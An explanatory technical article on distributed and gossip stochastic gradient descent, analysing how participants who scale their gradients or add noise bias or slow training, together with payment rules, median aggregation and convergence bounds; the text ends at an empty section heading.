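# Strategic and adversarial participants in distributed stochastic gradient descent: how they bias or stall training, and what convergence proofs guarantee

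## Distributed SGD and three ways an altered update can harm it

Distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD) trains one model across several machines, or across several organisations that keep their data to themselves. A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. Each participant (any machine or organisation that computes updates) uses its own data to find a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss. The participants then combine their proposed changes, apply the result to the model and repeat the process, often thousands of times. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) lists machine learning, multi-robot coordination and wireless networks among the uses of distributed SGD.

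Nearly all proofs that distributed SGD works assume that participants compute and send their updates honestly. An organisation may instead inflate its update so that the final model fits its own data better, and a firm may add noise to spoil its competitors' models. These participants are strategic, meaning that they alter their updates only when doing so raises their own payoff. A Byzantine participant, by contrast, may send anything, know everything and coordinate with others. The name comes from a computer science problem in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Whatever the motive, every altered update enters the same short calculation.

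### The update, with a server and without one

Let N participants hold N different data sets, and let fᵢ(x) be the average loss of a model with parameters x on participant i's data. The aim is to find the x that minimises the mean of these losses,

F(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) is the vector of slopes of the loss fᵢ at x. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step the other way lowers the loss. Computing it exactly would take a pass over all the data, so participant i instead draws a small random batch and computes an estimate gᵢ(x). The estimate is right on average, with variance at most σ², the gradient noise. This random sampling makes the method "stochastic".

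In the server setting a central machine collects the estimates, averages them, takes one step and sends the same model back to everyone:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ(x(t)).

The step size γ sets how far the model moves in one round, and the run lasts T rounds.

In the gossip setting there is no server. Each participant keeps its own copy xᵢ of the model and exchanges it only with its neighbours in a network. Chen and Wang write one round as

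xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) − γ · gᵢ(xᵢ(t)).

The mixing weight wᵢⱼ is positive when i and j are neighbours and zero when they are not. Each participant's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to one, and wᵢⱼ equals wⱼᵢ. Pu, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2019), in *A Sharp Estimate on the Transient Time of Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a variant in which participants take the gradient step before they average. In either order the mean x̄ of all the copies obeys

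x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − γ · (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ(t)),

because averaging with such weights spreads parameters around the network without changing their total. This is the server's formula again, except that each participant computes its gradient at its own copy. An altered gradient therefore enters the mean model with weight 1/N, with or without a server. A participant could also tamper with the copy that it passes on, but Chen and Wang prove that this amounts to some alteration of its gradient. (Telling different neighbours different things is a harder case.)

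How much worse gossip is than a server depends on how fast averaging removes disagreement. The averaging weights form a matrix W. For certain patterns of disagreement, one round of averaging only multiplies the pattern by a fixed number, an eigenvalue of W. Full agreement has eigenvalue 1. If ρ is the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, each round shrinks any disagreement to at most ρ times its former size. The spectral gap 1−ρ measures how fast the network mixes.

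In Chen and Wang's experiments, five participants form a ring, and each gives weight 0.3 to each of its two neighbours and 0.4 to itself. This gives ρ ≈ 0.585 and a gap of about 0.415, so ten rounds of averaging leave less than half a percent of the original disagreement. On a ring of 100 with the same weights, the gap is only about 0.0012, and halving the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement takes about 585 rounds.

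The absolute value in the definition matters because an eigenvalue of −1 also prevents agreement. If two participants swap models every round, their mixing matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and their models never agree. Papers define the gap slightly differently, and some leave out negative eigenvalues because their methods can handle them.

### Smooth, convex and strongly convex

The convergence guarantees that can be proved depend on three properties of the shape of F, which in one dimension all describe its curvature.

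A loss F is smooth with constant L if ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. In one dimension, the curvature never exceeds L. The constant L determines how large a step is safe, typically γ ≤ 1/L.

A loss is convex if it never curves downwards. It may have flat stretches, but any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. The function x⁴ − 2x² is not convex. It has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the gradient is also zero.

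A strongly convex loss F curves upwards by at least μ > 0 everywhere, meaning that (∇F(x) − ∇F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for all x and y. Such a loss has exactly one minimiser, x⋆. The standard example is the parabola F(x) = ½μ(x − x⋆)². Its slope is μ(x − x⋆), so the gradient pushes the model back towards x⋆ more strongly the further away it is.

The loss that equals ½x² between −1 and 1 and |x| − ½ elsewhere is convex, but it is not strongly convex for any positive μ because its curvature is zero on the straight parts. It is smooth with L = 1 and has a single minimiser at 0. Its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however far the model is from 0. Much of what follows depends on whether the gradient grows with distance from the minimiser or stays the same size.

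Theorems about convex losses show the effect of an altered update most clearly. Neural network losses are not convex, but some of the results below carry over to them.

### What honest participants can expect

If all N participants are honest, the average of their independent gradient estimates has variance σ²/N, so each extra participant reduces the variance. With a server and a suitably shrinking step size, the expected squared distance to the minimiser of a μ-strongly convex loss falls in proportion to σ²/(μ²NT) over T rounds. For a loss that is only convex, the guarantee is on the excess loss F(x) − F(x⋆), which falls in proportion to σR/√(NT), where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. A hundred times more rounds therefore cut the error a hundredfold in the strongly convex case but only tenfold in the convex case.

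Gossip can match this, eventually. For strongly convex losses Pu and colleagues prove that plain gossip SGD has exactly the same leading error term as SGD with a server. The step size is θ/(μt) with a constant θ, and when the gradient noise has constant variance the leading term is

θ²σ² / ((2θ − 1) · N · μ² · T).

The network affects only the remaining terms, of order T^(−3/2)/(√N(1−ρ)) and T^(−2)/(1−ρ)², which shrink faster as T grows. The leading term dominates after on the order of N/(1−ρ)² rounds. For participants connected in a line, this is of order N⁵, or about 100,000 rounds for ten participants, ignoring constants. On a random graph with enough links, the gap 1−ρ stays constant as the network grows, so the time is of order N.

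The network hinders training because participants compute gradients at different points. Suppose their losses are parabolas of equal curvature μ with different minimisers, and fix the step size so that γμ = 0.01. Setting x(t+1) = x(t) in the gossip update shows that a pattern of differences among the minimisers with eigenvalue π also appears among the participants' models, at a fraction γμ/(1 − π + γμ) of its size. For the slowest pattern, this fraction is about 2% on the five-ring and about 89% on the ring of 100. On the larger ring, each participant therefore ends up close to the model that best suits it and its nearest neighbours, and has hardly cooperated with participants on the far side. A shrinking step size removes the effect in the long run. Pu and colleagues use parabolas whose minimisers follow the slowest-mixing pattern to prove that their N/(1−ρ)² cannot be improved in general.

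In *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, Kluger, Attia and Koren (2026) ran plain gossip SGD on synthetic least-squares problems for 100,000 rounds. The final error was 0.0000048 on a ring of 4 nodes and 0.043 on a ring of 100, about nine thousand times worse, although the larger ring had used 25 times as many gradients.

Better algorithms close much of this gap. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the excess loss to ε, leaving out constants, logarithms and the starting distance. Here ζ is the spread of the participants' true gradients at the common minimiser.

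| Loss | Noise term | Remaining terms, plain gossip SGD | Remaining term, best method of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | σ²/(Nε²) | σ/(√(1−ρ) · ε√ε) + ζ/((1−ρ) · ε√ε) + 1/((1−ρ)ε) | 1/√((1−ρ)ε) |
| Strongly convex | σ²/(μNε) | √L · ζ/(μ(1−ρ)√ε) + L/(μ(1−ρ)) | √(L/(μ(1−ρ))) |

Kluger and colleagues proved the convex result. They apply momentum (steps that carry over part of the previous movement) to both the training and the averaging, and let participants compute gradients at points prepared one stage earlier, so they don't have to wait for the network. They also prove a matching lower bound on line-shaped networks, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of methods. Their result can be used to estimate how many participants can share a fixed total number of gradients without losing accuracy. With 100 million gradients and a well-connected network, the formulas allow around a hundred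 participants for plain gossip SGD and around a million for the new method, ignoring constants.

For strongly convex losses, *Accelerated Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent for Strongly Convex Optimization* (Sun and Yuan, 2026) gives the best bound. On the ring of 100, with L/μ = 100, its network term is about 290, compared with about 84,000 for plain gossip. However, participants have to compute more gradients, by a logarithmic factor.

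Plain gossip SGD also converges somewhat faster than older bounds suggested. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves a rate that depends on all the eigenvalues of W, not just the spectral gap. The bound improves noticeably when participants' data are nearly alike but only modestly when they differ, because the terms that account for data differences still depend on the gap. That dependence appears unavoidable.

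### One recursion with an error in it

Now let one participant send some mᵢ in place of its honest estimate gᵢ. The average changes by (mᵢ − gᵢ)/N. Split that change into its mean, which is a steady error e, and a random remainder, which adds to the noise. Every round then reads

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (∇F(x(t)) + e + n(t)),

where n(t) has mean zero and variance s². With honest participants and a server, e = 0 and s² = σ²/N. Work on biased SGD uses the same decomposition for errors of any origin. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) sums up one such result: the method converges to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of the bias sets the radius.

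The parabola F(x) = ½μ(x − x⋆)² shows why. Write d(t) = x(t) − x⋆ for the distance still to go. The recursion becomes

d(t+1) = (1 − γμ) · d(t) − γe − γn(t).

Take averages, so that the noise drops out, and unroll the recursion over T rounds:

mean of d(T) = (1 − γμ)^T · d(0) − (e/μ) · (1 − (1 − γμ)^T).

The effect of the starting distance fades, and the model settles at an offset of −e/μ from the minimum, where the true slope exactly balances the error. This offset does not depend on the step size, so smaller steps and longer training do not help. It does depend on the curvature μ, and the same error does more harm when the curvature is low. An error of 0.2 moves the limit by 0.4 when μ = 0.5 and by 20 when μ = 0.01. It raises the final loss by e²/(2μ), which is 0.04 in the first case and 2 in the second.

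The same holds in any number of dimensions. With γ ≤ 1/L, an honest step on a strongly convex loss multiplies the distance to x⋆ by at most 1 − γμ, a standard fact that Pu and colleagues also use. The error adds at most γ‖e‖ per round. The shrinkage and the error balance at a distance of ‖e‖/μ.

Extra noise behaves differently. Set e = 0 and follow the variance of d(t), which each round multiplies by (1 − γμ)² and increases by γ²s². It settles at

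γs² / (μ(2 − γμ)).

The error from added variance shrinks with the step size. If γ falls like θ/(μt), the iterate's variance falls like θ²s²/((2θ − 1)μ²T), which is the formula for honest participants with s² in place of σ²/N. The limit is unchanged, but the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to s². A participant that adds noise of variance v to its own gradient raises s² from σ²/N to σ²/N + v/N², so the others need 1 + v/(Nσ²) times as many rounds.

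Suppose one of ten participants adds noise with ten times the natural standard deviation. Then v = 100σ² and the factor is 11. The noise variance in the average is 1.1σ², compared with σ² for a single honest participant. If their data were alike, each of the other nine would do better to train alone.

So far e has been constant. It can also depend on where the model is, and a participant who knows the current gradient can exploit this. Let e = −λ∇F(x). On the parabola the mean distance then obeys

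d(t+1) = (1 − γμ(1 − λ)) · d(t).

At λ = 0.9, training runs at a tenth of its normal speed. At λ = 1, it stops wherever the model is, possibly in the first round. Above 1, the model climbs away from the minimum. One participant among ten can produce λ = 1 by sending the negative of the sum of the other nine gradients, and a plain average does not prevent this. Designers therefore replace the average with robust aggregation rules such as a median.

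An altered update can shift the point where training ends or stop training entirely. In both cases, training halts where ∇F(x) + e(x) = 0. A constant error makes that true at one wrong point, while an error of −∇F(x) makes it true everywhere. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) treats both together by bounding the squared bias by m‖∇F(x)‖² plus a fixed amount. If the fixed amount is zero and m is below 1, SGD still converges. If the fixed amount is positive, SGD reduces the squared gradient norm only to a floor of that order, which it reaches after finitely many rounds. An explicit example in the paper shows that the floor is tight, so a better proof cannot remove it. The result assumes only smoothness and therefore also covers non-convex losses.

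Gossip introduces a small e even when every participant is honest, because participants compute gradients at different copies. Kluger and colleagues bound the resulting error in the average gradient by L/√N times the overall disagreement. They keep this error under control because momentum methods are known to amplify a persistent error in the gradient. The methods with the best rates in the table use momentum, so they are sensitive to the kind of persistent error that a dishonest participant supplies. Neither of the two 2026 papers on faster methods considers dishonest participants.

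### Why convexity alone protects less

The shift e/μ grows without limit as μ goes to zero, and when a loss is merely convex, a constant error can make the model drift indefinitely. For example, if the loss is completely flat in some direction, it has no gradient along that direction to pull the model back. A constant error e in that direction then moves the model by γe in every round, for a total of γeT after T rounds.

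This does not increase the loss along a flat direction, but it does along a slight slope. Let the allowed region be the interval from 0 to D and let F(x) = sx, so that the minimiser is 0. An honest gradient pushes the model down towards 0 with strength s. An error slightly larger than s in the opposite direction outweighs the honest gradient in every round, so the model moves up until it reaches the boundary at D. The excess loss is then sD, just under the size of the error times D. Without the boundary, the loss rises for as long as the run lasts.

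This explains why bounds for convex losses multiply the error by the diameter of the allowed region. *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (2024) has a clean version for projected SGD, in which every step ends by moving the model to the nearest allowed point. Let G(t) be the gradient actually used in round t, altered or not. Summed over the rounds, the excess loss is at most

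‖x(0) − x⋆‖²/(2γ) + Σₜ [ (γ/2) · ‖G(t)‖² + (∇F(x(t)) − G(t)) · (x(t) − x⋆) ].

Honest noise averages out of the last product, because it has mean zero whatever the model's position. A constant error does not average out, and all one can say is that the product is at most ‖e‖ times D. Divide by T, let M bound the root-mean-square size of G(t), and choose γ = D/(M√T). The average excess loss is then at most

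DM/√T + ‖e‖ · D.

The first term is the usual 1/√T rate. The second is an error floor, which the interval example shows cannot be much lower in general.

Strong convexity gives a floor of ‖e‖²/(2μ) instead, which is much lower when the error is small. With ‖e‖ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and D = 100, the strongly convex floor is 0.0005 and the convex floor is 1. Halving the error cuts the strongly convex floor to a quarter but the convex floor only to a half. A designer can make a convex loss strongly convex by adding a penalty ½μ‖x‖², as ridge regression does, but the penalty also moves the minimiser.

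There is less theory on this middle case than one might expect. According to *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024), earlier analyses of biased SGD mostly dealt with strongly convex losses or smooth non-convex ones. The paper adds a result for convex losses with bounded slope.

### Strategic and Byzantine participants

The recursion takes e and s² as given. Where they come from is a separate matter, and here the literature splits in two.

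Researchers who study strategic participants ask whether anyone will cheat. They need a payoff to answer that. In Chen and Wang's version, participant i receives a reward that rises as the final model's loss on its own data falls, and pays the sum of whatever charges the rules impose along the way. In each round it may send

a · gᵢ + c · ξ,

with a scaling factor a ≥ 1 of its choice, a noise vector ξ of mean zero, and a noise level c. Scaling up pulls the model towards the participant's own data, and noise spoils the models of others. Chen and Wang leave out a < 1 because shrinking one's gradient usually reduces one's influence, which a rational participant would not want. The designer then looks for a payment rule, a formula that charges or pays participants according to what they send, under which honesty is nearly the best choice. A typical theorem says that a participant gains at most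 ε by cheating when everyone else is truthful. A scheme with that property is ε-incentive compatible.

Researchers who study Byzantine participants assume that up to b of the N participants send the worst possible messages, whatever their motives, and ask how much harm this can do. A typical theorem gives the error floor as a function of b/N, along with the breakdown point, which is the share of bad participants beyond which no guarantee is possible.

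Neither kind of theorem implies the other. A Byzantine guarantee covers strategic behaviour as long as there are at most b strategic participants, since a Byzantine participant may send anything a strategic one might. But it needs honest participants to outnumber the others, and in a market where every firm has the same incentive to inflate its gradient, there may be no honest participants. An incentive guarantee can cover N self-interested participants, but it does not cover a participant who is indifferent to the payoff. Chen and Wang acknowledge that under their payment rule, a saboteur who keeps sending tiny gradients might even collect money from the others. Their guarantee also considers only one participant deviating at a time, so it does not cover two firms that cheat together, whereas Byzantine guarantees allow for participants who coordinate freely.

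Much therefore depends on whether the list of profitable manipulations is complete. Chen and Wang believe theirs is the broadest that can raise a participant's payoff under general losses, but allow that broader ones may exist. The parabola example suggests at least one gap. Suppose ten participants have parabolas of equal curvature whose minimisers average 2, and one participant's minimiser is 5. Honest training ends at 2. If that participant scales its gradient, the result moves towards 5 but never reaches it. If it instead computes its gradients as if its minimiser were 35, the average of the ten minimisers becomes 5, and the model ends there. This manipulation is a constant e in the recursion. It falls outside the allowed actions because it is neither a scaling of the true gradient nor noise of mean zero, yet it is clearly profitable for a participant who can estimate the numbers needed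 to choose it.

The strategic and adversarial categories also overlap. A firm that adds noise to hurt a competitor is strategic because it acts for gain, but it slows training for the other participants as much as a saboteur with limited resources would. Which analysis applies depends on how much the firm would give up to do the damage, and the operator of a training job cannot determine that from the updates.

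## A participant that scales up its gradient

The mildest motive for altering an update is to make the final model fit one's own data better. A participant with only this aim, whose data differ from everyone else's, can compute its gradient honestly and then multiply it by a constant a > 1. In the recursion above, this adds the error e = ((a − 1)/N) · ∇fᵢ(x), which pulls the model towards the participant's own minimiser and shrinks as the model approaches it.

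### Counting a times in the average

Take the simplest task, estimating a mean. Participant i holds data with mean zᵢ, and its loss is the squared error (x − zᵢ)², with gradient 2(x − zᵢ). Honest training ends at the average z̄ of all the private means. If participant i scales its gradient, training comes to rest where the messages cancel:

a · (x − zᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (x − zⱼ) = 0, which gives x = (a · zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ) / (a + N − 1).

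This is a weighted mean in which the cheater has weight a and every other participant has weight 1. The model has moved a fraction (a−1)/(a+N−1) of the way from z̄ to zᵢ, leaving a fraction N/(a+N−1). The cheater's squared error therefore falls to (N/(a+N−1))² times its value at z̄, and the global error, the average over all participants, rises by ((a−1)/(a+N−1))² · ‖zᵢ − z̄‖². Chen and Wang prove a lemma with the same limits for gossip training with a shrinking step size.

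Suppose five participants have private means 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the first scales its gradient by 3. The limit moves from 2 to 30/7, or about 4.29. The cheater's error falls from 64 to about 32.7, while each other participant's error rises from 4 to about 18.4 and the global error rises from 16 to about 21.2.

The same scaling factor helps a cheater less when there are more participants. Among 100 participants, a = 3 cuts the cheater's error by only 4%, and halving its distance to the model takes a = N + 1 = 101. The gain also takes time to appear because noise hides the shift early in training. Chen and Wang's lemma therefore requires a minimum number of rounds, which is larger when the cheater's data are closer to the average.

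Scaling also amplifies the cheater's own sampling noise. With a shrinking step size, the effect of this extra noise vanishes over many rounds, but in a single round it remains. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-round version in which each participant sends one noisy measurement and a server averages them. With the means above and a noise variance of 100, its formula gives a best factor of 2.5, which lowers the first participant's expected squared error from 84 to 66. Without noise, the best factor is 5, which makes the average exactly 10. If the gap between a participant's mean and the average is small compared with the noise, scaling up does not lower its error.

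For general losses, the scaled run minimises F(x) + ((a−1)/N) · fᵢ(x). If every fᵢ is μ-strongly convex, the minimiser moves by at most

(a − 1) · ‖∇fᵢ(x⋆)‖ / (μ(a + N − 1)),

and parabolas of equal curvature attain this bound. However large a is, the shift never exceeds ‖∇fᵢ(x⋆)‖/μ.

Merely convex losses have no such cap, and a small increase in the scaling factor a can make the model jump. For example, the absolute error |x − zᵢ| has slope 1 or −1 however far x is from zᵢ, so scaling a participant's gradient by a has the same effect as counting that participant a times. With the same five means and absolute errors instead of squared ones, the model stays at 0 until a passes 4, then jumps to 10.

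A participant can also have more influence without cheating if its loss is steeper. Chakarov and colleagues give an example with four losses, x², (x−1)² + 1, 3(x−2)² + 2 and (x−½)² + 3. The third is three times as steep as the others, so its owner has three times the weight in honest training, which ends at x = 1.25. If the first participant triples its gradient, training ends at 0.9375 instead. Its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third participant's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The other two participants' losses also fall, but the average loss rises. From a single message, a server cannot distinguish a scaled gradient from the gradient of a loss that is actually steep.

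### When everyone scales

If all participants scale their gradients by the same a, the factor is common to every term, so the limit does not change, but the step size becomes aγ. On a parabola with γμ = 0.8, an honest round leaves a fifth of the model's offset from the minimum. With a = 3, each round multiplies the offset by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the model overshoots further each time and training diverges. With a = 3 and γμ = 0.1, training still converges, but the variance of the final model is about 3.4 times as large as with honest participants.

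So no participant gains, but each still has a reason to increase its scaling factor a. As long as the limit differs from a participant's own mean, a larger a moves the limit closer to that mean, and only the risk of making training diverge discourages this.

Chakarov and colleagues derive the equilibrium of this race in the one-round game. Participants' private means vary with variance v around a common mean, which itself has variance V around zero, and each participant fixes its factor in advance. With many participants and equally good data, the equilibrium factor is 1 + v/V. The joint estimate then overstates the common mean by the fraction v/V, which raises everyone's expected squared error from v to v + v²/V. If the two variances are equal, the error doubles.

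### A charge on long updates

A server can make scaling expensive with a payment rule. In round t, Chakarov and colleagues charge participant i

pᵢ(t) = C_t · ( ‖mᵢ(t)‖² − (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖mⱼ(t)‖² ),

where mᵢ(t) is the message it sent. A participant whose update is longer than the others' pays, and one whose update is shorter receives money. Each squared length appears once as a charge and N−1 times as a credit of 1/(N−1), so all payments sum to zero in every round. That property is budget balance: the server needs no outside money and makes no profit.

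Let Uᵢ be participant i's utility, its reward minus its total payments. In symbols, ε-incentive compatibility requires that, for every participant i and every strategy s open to it,

E[Uᵢ(all honest)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(i plays s, the others honest)] − ε.

The rule works because the benefit of scaling grows at most linearly while the charge grows quadratically. Let h be the root-mean-square length that a participant adds to its gradient in one round. This addition moves the model by about γh/N. If the reward changes by at most K times the distance the final model moves, the benefit is at most B_t · h for some number B_t. The charge rises by C_t(a² − 1)E‖gᵢ‖², which is at least C_t · h² when a ≥ 1. If the designer chooses a tolerance δ and sets C_t = B_t/δ, the net gain is at most B_t(h − h²/δ), which is negative once h exceeds δ.

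The five participants with means 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 show what this costs. Ignore noise and the first rounds, and keep C constant over T rounds. Once the model has come to rest at some x, the messages sum to zero, so the first participant's message must be equal and opposite to the other four together. Its length is 8x, theirs are 2x each, and it pays C(64x² − 4x²) = 60Cx² per round. Its total cost is

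(10 − x)² + 60 · C · T · x²,

which is smallest at x = 10/(1 + 60CT). With CT = 1/15 that is x = 2, the honest result. Repeating the calculation for the participants at 0 gives the same value of CT, so one constant makes honesty best for everybody.

The charge depends only on the final model, so it also covers a participant that keeps inventing data with a false mean. This manipulation is outside the class allowed in the theorem by Chakarov and colleagues.

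Even when it is honest, the first participant pays 16 over the run and each of the others receives 4, purely because the first participant's data are unusual. A fixed subsidy could compensate it without changing the incentives. The constant must also be close to the right value. If it is doubled, the first participant does best by halving its gradient, and the theorem does not consider scaling factors between 0 and 1.

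### What the theorem guarantees

Chakarov and colleagues prove their results for smooth, strongly convex losses. With gradient noise of variance σ² and step size 4/(μ(η+t)), where η = 4L/μ, their convergence theorem bounds the expected excess loss after T rounds by the larger of

16L(2δ² + σ²) / (3Nμ²(η+T)) and (η+1)(F(x(1)) − F(x⋆)) / (η+T).

This bound is too optimistic. Both terms fall like 1/T, as in honest training, and δ appears only as a little extra noise. The proof applies a standard SGD result that requires the average message to be an unbiased estimate of ∇F, and steady scaling makes it biased. For example, suppose two participants have losses ½(x−1)² and ½(x+1)², with no noise, and the first scales its gradient by 1 + δ. Its message stays within δ of the truth near the end of training, which meets the theorem's condition, but the model settles at δ/(2+δ) instead of 0. If all participants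 stay within δ of the truth, the error floor can be as high as δ²/(2μ). The designer can lower the floor by choosing a smaller δ, but this has a drawback.

That price appears in the bound on payments. Let ζ² bound how far any participant's squared gradient length can differ from that of the average gradient, and let ρ² bound the difference between any two participants' noise variances. When δ is small, the part of the bound that comes from these differences is

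√2 · K · S · (2ζ² + ρ²) / (Nδ),

where S is a sum over rounds. The published bound lacks the division by δ, but C_t contains it, and the units do not match without it. Halving the tolerance therefore doubles this part. The 1/N is good news for large groups: each participant has less influence on the model, so a smaller charge deters it.

The weak point is the sum S = Σ γ_t√P_t, where P_t is the product of the factors 2(1 − 2γμ + γ²L²) over all rounds after t. As the step size shrinks, each factor tends to 2, so √P_t grows by about √2 for each remaining round. In a run of 10,650 rounds, the length of one of their experiments, these step sizes multiply the first charge by more than 10^1,500. The bound on what a cheater can gain also contains S. Chen and Wang object that the guarantee is lost as T goes to infinity, which is true of the theorem as stated.

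However, this comes from the proof, and the incentives themselves are weaker. The proof picks up the factor of 2 by applying the inequality (p+q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q² once per round, and applying the triangle inequality to root-mean-square distances avoids it. For step sizes up to 1/L, the distance between two honest runs that start at different points is multiplied by at most 1 − γμ/2 each round, so the effect of an old push gradually fades. The rewards from small pushes of size δ in every round then add up to at most 2Kδ/(μN), however long the run. A constant charge of C = 4K/(μNδT) outweighs the reward from any larger push. As in the example, the product CT does not grow with T.

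When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the effects of earlier manipulation on the model need not fade. The corresponding bound is Kδ/N times the sum of the step sizes, which grows like √T when the step size γ falls like 1/√t, so the designer would have to tighten δ for longer runs.

The proof also compares the reward from cheating only with the charge in the same round. But a participant that has pulled the model towards itself has smaller honest gradients afterwards, which changes its later payments. When the losses are parabolas of equal curvature and C is constant, this offsets up to 1/(N−1) of the charge for a single push, or a quarter with five participants. With only two, their messages are equal and opposite once the model settles, so apart from noise neither pays anything and the rule cannot deter steady scaling.

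A further problem is that, in the first version of the paper, Chakarov and colleagues projected the model back onto a bounded set after every step. Their rate assumed that the probability of this projection ever changing the model within T rounds is of order 1/(NT). With a fixed set and a fixed step-size schedule, that probability cannot fall as T grows, so the assumption can hold for every T only if the probability is zero, which rules out Gaussian noise, for example. Enlarging the set as T grows might satisfy the condition, but the payment bound in that version grows with the set's diameter. Chen and Wang raise the same conflict.

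The later version drops the projection and instead assumes that the reward's slope is at most K everywhere. This removes the contradiction but excludes the most natural reward, the negative of the participant's own loss, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit. A reward that levels off as the loss grows can still have a bounded slope. Without a bounded region, even parabolas with different minimisers violate the assumption behind ζ². The theory is therefore soundest when something other than projection keeps the model in a bounded region.

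In experiments, Chakarov and colleagues used a small constant C instead of the theorem's C_t. They divided each dataset among three participants, let one scale its gradients by a factor of up to 3, and trained neural networks, whose losses are not convex. On handwritten characters and on next-character prediction in Shakespeare, scaling benefited the participant when there were no charges, but not once C was large enough. On a Twitter sentiment task, it brought little benefit even without charges. The other two participants were always honest, so the experiments do not show what happens when all three respond to the charging rule.

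Chen and Wang's mechanism for gossip training also uses payments, which neighbours make to each other directly.

### Medians instead of payments

A server can also remove the benefit of exaggeration by changing how it combines the reports. Suppose participants vote once on a single number, and each prefers results closer to its own ideal. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that strategic considerations favour the median of the reported ideals. A voter whose ideal lies above the median changes nothing by reporting a higher number, and can move the median only by reporting a number below it, which moves the result away from its ideal. A rule like this, under which no voter can gain by lying, is called strategyproof.

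With an even number of voters, the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle reports breaks this property. If two voters have ideals 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Adding a fictitious voter with a fixed report restores the property.

For models with many parameters, taking the median of each coordinate separately is strategyproof for one voter at a time, but a coalition may still gain by misreporting. It can also produce a point far from what any voter wants. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) is (0,0,0).

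The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all reports, is (⅓,⅓,⅓). Each report pulls on it with the same force, however far away the report is. In mean estimation without noise, a server gets the same result by rescaling every gradient to length one, so the factor a has no effect.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that the geometric median is not strategyproof, even though every voter pulls on it with equal force. The paper measures the gain from a lie as the distance from the voter's ideal point to the honest result, divided by the distance from that point to the result after lying. In a simple case with three voters, one of them very far away, this ratio comes close to 1.15. In general it has no finite bound. The worst cases arise when the other reports fall almost on a line and the liar's ideal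 point is in a very specific place.

The gain from lying is bounded when there are many voters whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The bound depends on Λ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the average distance at the geometric median. If the curvature is the same in all directions, a lie gains almost nothing. At Λ = 4, the guaranteed limit on the gain ratio is between 1.25 and 4. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that strategic voters do best to move their reports towards the directions in which opinion is already most divided, which flattens the distribution and increases everyone else's incentive to do the same.

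Even a strategyproof median can increase the global error, because it is not the mean. For the private means 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and the global error is 20. The average gives an error of 16 when everyone is honest and about 21.2 when one participant scales its gradient by 3, so the median is only slightly better than the manipulated average. Under the median, the participant at 10 has an error of 100 and little reason to take part.

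Training also involves many votes, because the server combines gradients in every round. Each time, a participant would most like the step that lands on its own minimiser, which is usually many times longer than its gradient. Moulin assumes that voters care about the result of the vote itself, but a participant in SGD cares only about the final model. When the parameters interact, it may accept a bad result on one parameter because that changes how the other participants vote on another parameter.

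When gradients are noisy, the participant can also bias the median, even with one parameter. Suppose all N participants have the same data and curvature μ, and each gradient carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An honest participant's message falls above or below the median roughly at random, but a participant that always sends an extreme value in the same direction always falls on the same side. For large N, this shifts the limit by about 1.25σ/(μN). The shift does not grow with the size of the exaggeration, whereas under a plain average it would. In the experiments of Chakarov and colleagues, scaling likewise had a smaller effect under a coordinate-wise median than under averaging.

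## Competitors that add noise and participants that save effort

A participant that scales its gradient changes where training ends. Adding random noise with mean zero does not change the end point, but it makes each round less informative, so with a shrinking step size it mainly slows training. Some participants add noise deliberately because they benefit when a competitor's model is worse. Others send noisier gradients because they compute them from fewer examples to save money.

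### Ten participants, one of them noisy

Suppose ten participants have the same data, and each gradient has noise of variance σ². If all are honest, the average has variance σ²/10. If one of them adds independent noise of variance 90σ², its message has variance 91σ², and the variance of the average becomes

(9σ² + 91σ²)/100 = σ².

If one of ten participants adds noise with about 9.5 times the standard deviation of the natural noise, the averaged gradient has the same variance as one honest gradient, so the other nine might as well train alone. In a group of N, the added noise must have a variance of N(N−1)σ² to cancel the benefit of collaboration, where σ² is the variance of one honest gradient. A saboteur among 100 participants therefore needs almost 100 times the natural standard deviation.

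Once noise dominates the error, reaching a given accuracy takes ten times as many rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, the excess loss is ten times as large if the loss is strongly convex and about 3.2 times as large if it is only convex.

The noise hurts the cheater less than the other participants, because the cheater knows what it added. If the group is estimating a mean, the cheater can subtract its own noise, divided by the number of participants N, from the average that the server returns. This is harder in SGD, because the noise has already changed the model at which everyone computes the next gradient. If the loss is a parabola of known curvature, the cheater can still calculate how much of each past disturbance remains, but it can't do this for most losses.

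### Why competitors never stop at a finite amount

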